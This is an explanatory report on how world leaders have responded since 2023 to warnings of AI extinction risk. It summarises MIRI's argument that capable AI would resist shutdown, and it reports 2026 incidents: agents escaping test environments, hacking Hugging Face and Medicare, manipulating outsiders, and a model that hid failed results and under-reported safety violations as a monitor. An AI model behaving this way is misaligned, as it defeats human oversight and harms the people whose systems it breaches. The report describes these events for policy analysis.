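# Heads of government, the risk of human extinction from AI, and agreements between rivals based on self-interest

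## The danger that leaders are being warned about

Since 2023, presidents and prime ministers have spoken of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as something that people might lose control of, and in 2026 the American and Chinese presidents put it on the agenda of their meetings. Although their countries are rivals and trust each other little, some people think the two could agree on limits, because an AI that nobody controls would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. According to this argument from self-interest, each rival is better off if both hold back, even counting only its own gains and losses. The strength of the argument depends on exactly what people fear and how good their reasons are.

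### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Each of these can write software, draft a contract and work on a mathematical proof. A chess program that beats every human is not frontier AI, because it can only play chess. Frontier systems increasingly work as agents, meaning they carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

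Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. It would outperform experts in physics, persuasion, military planning and running a company by as much as a chess program outperforms a grandmaster. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of SI may just mean the chatbots already on sale.

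Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. A company might order a system to shut down and find that it has already copied itself to machines the company cannot locate. Control could also be lost in a less dramatic way, if the off switch still worked but a country's banks and power stations depended on the system so heavily that turning it off would do more harm than any government would accept.

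An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing power over its future. This includes a future in which everybody survives but AI systems make every important decision from then on. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI, with little or no human involvement. A model designs and trains its successor, the successor is better at designing models, and the next one arrives sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway version an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If the first new generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the waits are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never reaches 24 months. If each generation is instead much harder to improve than the last, the waits stop shrinking and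 no explosion happens. Until 2026, outsiders had very little evidence about which pattern real AI research follows.

### From capable AI to extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has worked on the subject for two decades, holds the most pessimistic view of any well-known group and is unusually explicit about its reasoning. MIRI's *The Problem* first argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned from scratch to outplay every human in three days, without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting more chips is often enough to enlarge an AI. MIRI therefore expects AI to pass through the human range quickly and to improve even faster once AI systems do the work of improving AI.

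MIRI also claims that such a system would pursue goals, meaning that it would keep steering toward some outcome when obstacles come up, as a chess program keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. This requires no feelings or desires. Companies want agents that finish long and difficult jobs, which takes this kind of persistence. But human interference is also an obstacle. A system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and commands more resources. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to resist shutdown and correction, even though nobody had programmed a survival instinct into it.

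The danger would be smaller if developers could choose an AI's goals, but MIRI argues that they cannot, at least with present methods. Engineers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and they understand the result poorly. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants and produced a taste for sugar that served them well until junk food was invented. Good behavior in tests does not show that a system has the intended goals, because a system that behaved well only while it was too weak to do otherwise would pass the same tests.

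On this view, a superintelligence whose goals left people out would drive them extinct without any malice, because it would have other uses for the land, energy and matter they depend on. It would also have a reason to remove the one species able to build a competing superintelligence. Even if it ignored people, industry growing at machine speed could make the planet too hot or too polluted for them. MIRI expects humans to lose a conflict with a superintelligence for the same reason an eleventh-century army would lose to a modern one.

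This argument applies no matter who builds the system. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the wrong goals would not give its makers power over others. In MIRI's phrase, "you don't thereby 'have' an ASI; rather, the ASI has you." This is the part of the case that could interest a government with no concern for anyone outside its borders.

### Where the chain may break

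MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully. The argument can be divided into four steps: AI far surpasses humans, it pursues goals persistently, the goals are wrong, and the result is lethal. To reach 90% overall, each step needs a probability of about 97%, given the ones before it. At 80% each, the total falls to 41%, and at 50% each, to about 6%. These figures are only illustrations, but a reader can seriously doubt every step and still end up with a risk that no regulator would accept from a power station.

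The main alternative picture comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world and were still "normal" technologies, and they reject treating it as something like a separate species. Much of their case concerns speed. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, the early use of those products, and the adaptation of whole organizations. He stresses the big gap between models and useful products. In this picture, AI gains power over the world only when people choose to adopt it. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply posted online, Narayanan and Kapoor also regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.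 If they are right, control will not pass suddenly to a machine, and ordinary institutions will have time to react.

Others accept that superintelligence could be built but doubt that it would kill everyone. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then only two or three vague paragraphs on how everybody dies. He argues that moving the material for a machine civilization around the globe would take a long time, and that somebody would probably notice preparations for a worldwide attack. MIRI partly agrees. It concedes that a mind that thought ten thousand times faster than ours would not invent things ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but it expects such a mind to need far fewer experiments. Kaveh's objection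 seems strong against predictions of extinction within a few years. It is weaker against the possibility of a permanent loss of control, which could happen without moving material around the world.

Some people who share much of MIRI's worry make a narrower objection. In the discussion under *The Problem* on LessWrong, a web forum, one critic argued that the text relies on AI passing the human level very quickly. The critic thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if AIs of roughly human ability were around for three years first. A defender compared the problem to raising a dragon. However slowly it grows, what its keepers learned while it was young and harmless has to work the first time on an adult that can burn down the city. The critic agreed that lessons from weak systems would have to be applied to dangerous ones in this way, but asked why that would probably fail. Disagreement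 over whether such lessons carry over probably explains much of the gap between a 90% estimate of the risk and a 10% one, and nobody has yet found a safe way to test whether they do.

### Who has given the warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the whole world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives of Microsoft and Google also signed, but no Meta executives did. The Decoder's *Existential risk*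 reports that leading AI scientists in both the United States and China signed.

The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, which must have made it easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that one purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously, so that each could speak about it without seeming eccentric. The heads of three leading AI companies had now said publicly that their industry's products might cause human extinction.

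Estimates of the risk vary widely. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments to assume a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years, and also, in April 2024, that he actually put the risk above 50%. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That same month Jacob Coxon, another researcher, resigned from Anthropic in protest. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. All of these figures are the beliefs of informed people rather than calculations from data, so politicians have reason to take notice of them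 but cannot use them to settle who is right.

### What changed in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research that produces AI. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI. METR's team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They reviewed Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed roughly fifteen employees.

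The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, a laboratory that used to advance by one unit a year now advances by two, and AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the additional unit.

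The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which much research doesn't have. Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

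METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Mowshowitz concluded that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. One doubling is consistent with both patterns described earlier, waits that keep shrinking and waits that shrink once and level off. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

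Over the summer, AI agents had also acted against their developers' wishes. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; METR counted more than 700 agents taking part, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a similar incident that month, in which agents running on an Anthropic model manipulated people outside their test.

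Experts disagree about how to describe this episode. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, is quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) as saying that the OpenAI agent cheated at its task and had not gone rogue. His description is probably the better one, but it is not very reassuring, because MIRI's argument requires an AI to persist despite limits that humans set, not to rebel. The episode was still far from a full loss of control, since investigators could later reconstruct what the agents had done and OpenAI could act on the findings.

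Both developments make Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption less reassuring, because neither company had to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt. Anthropic is the first user of its own models, and the OpenAI agents ran on a research model that the company kept for internal use.

### Who builds frontier AI

American companies lead AI development, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (based in London but owned by Google) in front. Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. METR lists all six except xAI among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. China's strongest developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, whose best models trail the best American ones by months.

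Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how long ago an American model first reached the test score that a Chinese model reaches today. This method works only for models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one. Several Chinese companies also release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, for anyone to download, and no government can recall a model after that.

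For diplomacy, the concentration matters more than the exact gap. Two governments have legal authority over nearly every frontier AI company, so an agreement between them would cover most of the activity that worries people.

### The forms an agreement can take

A declaration states a shared view but doesn't oblige anyone to act, which is why rivals can often agree on one. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but the declaration did not require either side to scrap any warheads. Declarations can still be useful to officials who later want to hold their own government to its word.

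A communication channel commits the parties to talk, and one for AI would not slow anybody's research. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A similar line for AI would let one government tell the other that a system had escaped from a laboratory on its territory, before the other mistook the resulting intrusions for a deliberate attack.

A political commitment is a government's promise to act in a certain way, made without legal force. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to respect one another's borders and their own citizens' rights, but deliberately kept the text from being a treaty. Leaders can make such a commitment quickly and without asking a legislature, but their successors can drop it just as quickly.

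A binding treaty creates obligations under international law. In the United States it needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which is hard to get for anything controversial. Treaties usually contain rules for withdrawal, and some provide for verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit factories. But some binding treaties include no inspections, and a government can admit foreign inspectors under a purely political promise. For a government that expects its rival to cheat, inspections may matter more than whether the agreement is legally binding.

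## How heads of government have responded since 2023

Most leaders of large countries have by now said something about the dangers of AI, so a speech is weak evidence that a government takes them seriously. What the leader does afterwards is better evidence. A scale with five steps helps to keep the cases apart:

- Mentioning the risk: the leader includes it in a list of AI's effects, or quotes somebody else's warning.
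- Warning of it: the leader says that it could really happen and that governments must act.
- Setting up an institution: the government pays people to study the risk or test for it.
- Proposing an agreement: the leader asks other governments to make commitments.
- Accepting a binding limit: a law or treaty stops the leader's own government or companies from doing something they wanted to do.

Each step is a greater commitment than the last, but the sacrifice doesn't grow evenly. An institution needs a budget every year, while leaders can propose an agreement in a speech, and they give up least by doing so when they expect the other countries to refuse. Only a binding limit necessarily requires a country to give up something it wanted.

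### The first warnings and the Bletchley summit

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, and proposed an international panel of scientists like the one that advises governments on climate change. The UN General Assembly created a panel of this kind in August 2025 to report the evidence to governments, though it has no power to restrict anyone.

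Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023 that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, but said Britain would not rush to regulate, which ruled out a binding limit for the time being.

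A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He had invited China over objections from members of his own party, arguing that no AI strategy was serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, signed the Bletchley Declaration.

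According to the declaration, the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of the danger, meaning that an AI might pursue something its makers never intended. It does not use the word "extinction". The signatories promised to identify risks together, build up the science and keep meeting, but none of them had to change anything its companies were doing. Fewer governments supported a text that called for action. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

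### From safety to investment

The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer than the other summits to setting a limit on AI development. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company chooses its own levels, and no government enforces the promise.

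The emphasis shifted from safety towards investment at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Emmanuel Macron of France, who chaired the summit with Narendra Modi of India, used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain, by then under Keir Starmer, objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Within days, Starmer's government renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

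Modi hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He warned that AI without direction would bring disruption, but the meeting dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. More than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, whose commitments were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration had roughly three times as many signatories as the one at Bletchley and said less about danger. Later hosts had invited more countries, but the declarations had also become easier to sign.

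Leaders who sound worried about AI are often worried about something other than human extinction. Mark Carney of Canada was concerned about dependence when he told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that countries like Canada should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the companies that own the largest data centers. The next month Pedro Sánchez of Spain asked prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok over AI-generated sexual images of children. Both problems are serious, and Sánchez was prepared to confront large companies over one of them, but a government could solve both and be no closer to keeping control of a superintelligence.

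### The call from Finland and Norway

Leaders again spoke about loss of control after incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their tests. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities.

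The signatories mainly ask for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On the scale, this counts as proposing an agreement. The content is much firmer than anything in the Bletchley Declaration because companies can fail a mandatory test.

The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands, in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, also endorsed the appeal, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). Four days after the launch, support had grown to 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), which noted that the United States and China had stayed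 out. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned what global rules for frontier AI can achieve without those two. Britain had not signed either when the General Assembly's debate began, as Wingate (2026) reports in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

On 20 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese urged the United States and China to cooperate on the risks of AI, according to Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026). He addressed the UN General Assembly four days later. The day before that speech, news had broken that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026). Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international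 law* (2026) reports that Albanese told the assembly nobody could entrust the UN's mission "solely to the great powers".

In another declaration, made in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). Stubb took part by video. The declaration includes companies that run the tests, but a pledge is easier to abandon than the mandatory testing Stubb had asked for in September.

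### Britain between July and November 2026

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government never introduced a bill to impose it. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, succeeded Starmer in July 2026.

Burnham's new government began by describing the problem to Parliament. On 7 September its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. He added that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is a little more than fivefold a year.

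More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026). In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.

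On 22 September, in his first speech to the General Assembly, Burnham himself went on to propose an agreement. He called decisions about AI "too important to be left to chance" and promised to make the subject central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, aiming for a single set of global principles and standards. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also announced an AI defense partnership with the United States, hours after President Trump had told the same assembly that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI.

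### The letter of 29 November

Burnham's warning became much sharper after the two directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their argument starts from the fact that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the measures behind this claim. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

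The directors argue that if this continues, AI systems could do more and more of the work of developing AI, and development could speed up while people become less able to monitor those systems. They write that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also see no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be good enough for substantially more capable systems.

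Their results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show why monitoring worries them. In the institute's evaluation, the model hid failed results from reviewers. As a reviewer itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The extra information made its reviews worse, which is a problem for any plan to have AI supervise AI. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so its good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

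The directors' conclusion is much more cautious than MIRI's. They believe that AI may outgrow people's ability to supervise it if nothing changes, and that serious harm could follow, but they "remain highly uncertain". It is still remarkable that a government's own testers believe this, since they have had access to frontier models for three years and have no product to sell. However, an institute that studies a danger gains budget and standing when ministers take that danger seriously.

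### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question the prime minister. Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI without humans involved. Burnham answered by reading out two passages of the letter, and asked people to see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

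Some press reports confused Burnham's words with the institute's. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Parliament's official record, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), shows that this was Burnham's own comment, made between the two passages he read out. The passage he had just read called the matter "highly uncertain". He also told the committee that the world was at a tipping point, a bolder claim than either passage makes.

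The session was also urgent because of a second danger, AI-assisted cyberattacks. Three days earlier, an attack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In these attacks, people misuse AI that does what they tell it, and better passwords and faster repairs help against them. Loss of control is a different problem with different remedies, but the attacks are what voters notice. On 2 December, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case one stopped working (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

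Burnham presented four principles, which his office calls guardrails. In the summary by the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), they are:

- Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
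- AI for good: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Control is the most important of these guardrails and the hardest to meet. A strict reading would rule out the frontier models already on sale if nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and a loose reading would allow almost anything. Diplomats will eventually have to write a text that falls somewhere between the two, and Burnham has not yet specified where.

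Companies could act on transparency and verification now. Burnham told the committee that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail that his office left out of its summary. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would cooperate. Burnham replied that people in the labs had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company that wants governments to intervene may still object to showing them its files.

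The last guardrail could divide the G20. Burnham wants developers to concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors, but several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs for free. None of the four guardrails limits how capable an AI may become or how fast developers may advance it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. On 28 November he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asking what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. He was due to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI later. He credited Sunak with founding the institute that had warned Burnham. The institute is probably the best argument for setting up institutions early, because Sunak gave up little to found it in 2023, and three years later it changed the position of a prime minister from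 another party.

### The Manchester Compact and the G20

Burnham wants the guardrails to become a "Manchester Compact", which the leaders of the G20 would sign at their summit in November 2027. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its great advantage here is that the United States and China both belong. But it cannot make law, has no permanent staff and works by consensus, and its declarations are political commitments.

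The G20's commitments have a mixed record. In 2019 the group endorsed principles for human-centered AI, but no developer seems to have slowed down because of them. In 2021 its leaders backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, which many countries then wrote into law. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. G20 agreements can therefore change national laws, but a leading member can withdraw after one election.

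The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and hosts the leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Britain takes over. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before then. Setting out its earlier plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop good practice with the companies, which might later inform formal standards.

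The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Trump's September post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham could pursue a compact without him, as the other G20 members adopted a declaration when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. But a compact without the Americans would leave out the companies that lead the field.

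The other difficulty is that the meeting may come too late. Burnham conceded to the committee that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. A little over a year of preparation is fast by diplomatic standards, but if the simple extrapolation from METR's figures is right, full recursive self-improvement could arrive before the leaders meet in Manchester.

### Principles abroad before a law at home

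Critics had faulted Britain's approach well before the Liaison Committee met. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to be seen as leading the world on AI rules but struggled to decide how strict they should be and which dangers they should cover. A month earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had called the existing law "patchy and confused" and demanded immediate action. The committee was chiefly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation also leaves Britain poorly placed to enforce rules about greater dangers.

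When the Liaison Committee asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for such a law. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham accepted that it does not cover the wider problems of AI.

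There is a reasonable case for Burnham's order of events. The companies that matter most are American, and a British law could influence them mainly by threatening their access to British customers, who are a small part of their market. If Britain wrote strict rules alone, developers might release their models there later. On this view, Britain has little power to compel others and does best by being useful to them. Without claiming that Britain has unique wisdom, Burnham described its task as convening others and giving them a common language, backed by an institute whose expertise he is offering to other governments.

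This defense is weaker for verification than for the other guardrails. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require it to admit independent experts without first seeking agreement in Miami. Such a law would show that the idea works and give Britain an example to cite when it asks other countries to do the same. It would also burden Britain's only leading laboratory, which might then move its most sensitive work to California. The government may have good reasons to avoid that risk, but it will be asking other countries to take the same kind of risk.

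### Who has accepted a cost?

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A South Korean law in force since January 2026 sets safety duties for very large models. Both laws are binding, but neither prohibits building a superintelligence.

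Nearly all the companies affected by Europe's rules for large AI models are foreign. The main exception is Mistral, a French company, which gave France a reason to oppose binding rules. While negotiators were settling the law in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for such models with a code of conduct. That December, Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

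Britain has responded with spending but has set no limit on what a developer may build. ABC News puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, which implies about $80 million for Britain. The latest British budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defense and the protection of schools and hospitals.

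The countries that launched the Finnish and Norwegian appeal have asked for the strictest rules and would give up the least, because none of them is home to a frontier AI company. An AI that escaped human control would threaten Finland as much as the United States, while the profits and military power from leading the field would go mostly to other countries. A Finnish leader who thought only of Finland would therefore sincerely want limits. The choice is much harder for a president whose own country's companies are ahead, so the many signatures from smaller countries are poor evidence of what Washington or Beijing would accept.

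## What the American and Chinese presidents have agreed about AI

The best evidence of what the United States and China would accept is what they have already agreed to. After most meetings, each government publishes its own account, known as a readout, and the two often differ. If a promise appears in both, either government can later hold the other to it. If only one government reports it, the promise may be real, or it may be only a remark that the other president did not dispute. The AI promises that both governments confirm are modest, and only American officials have reported the more ambitious recent ones.

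### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed only that their officials would talk about AI, as both governments confirmed. Press reports had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

At the same meeting, Xi agreed to reopen several military channels that China had cut off in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. The channels had nothing to do with her trip, and China could likewise cut off a channel for AI over an unrelated dispute.

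The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, and a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese team. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

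At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American and Chinese readouts. This is still the most specific commitment about AI that both governments have confirmed.

The two presidents gave up little by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made this its policy in 2022, and neither country is known to want a computer that launches missiles by itself. The statement also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still sort the radar data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might simply approve it. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to see how much the software does.

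But American officials had been publicly urging China to make this commitment for months, and China had held back. The Lima agreement therefore shows that China's president will agree to a definite limit on the use of AI, at least when the limit rules out something neither side wants to do.

### From Busan to Beijing

The AI talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He first met Xi that term in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to China's account of the meeting, Xi listed AI among possible fields for cooperation, alongside telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

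Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 seems to have produced nothing on AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, does not mention AI. The results it lists include Chinese orders for 200 Boeing planes, more than 400 aircraft engines and over $10 billion of farm products. Trump cared most about trade and the war with Iran, and Xi about Taiwan.

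In Beijing, Xi also proposed "constructive strategic stability" as a formula for the whole relationship. Chinese officials have since used the phrase to justify cooperation on particular subjects, including AI. CSIS expected the visit to be the first of four meetings in 2026, followed by Washington in September, Shenzhen in November and Miami in December. That many meetings would give officials more deadlines than usual to work towards.

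### Washington in September

By September, AI agents had broken out of their tests at American companies, and the heads of several of those companies were calling for a slowdown. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade talks, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva because diplomats had run them outside the trade talks.

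Attaching AI to the trade talks has advantages, because the trade officials already meet regularly, have direct access to both presidents and have reached agreements before. But they are not experts on AI, and a quarrel about tariffs could delay a discussion about escaped software. Either government could also start to offer cooperation on safety only in return for a concession elsewhere.

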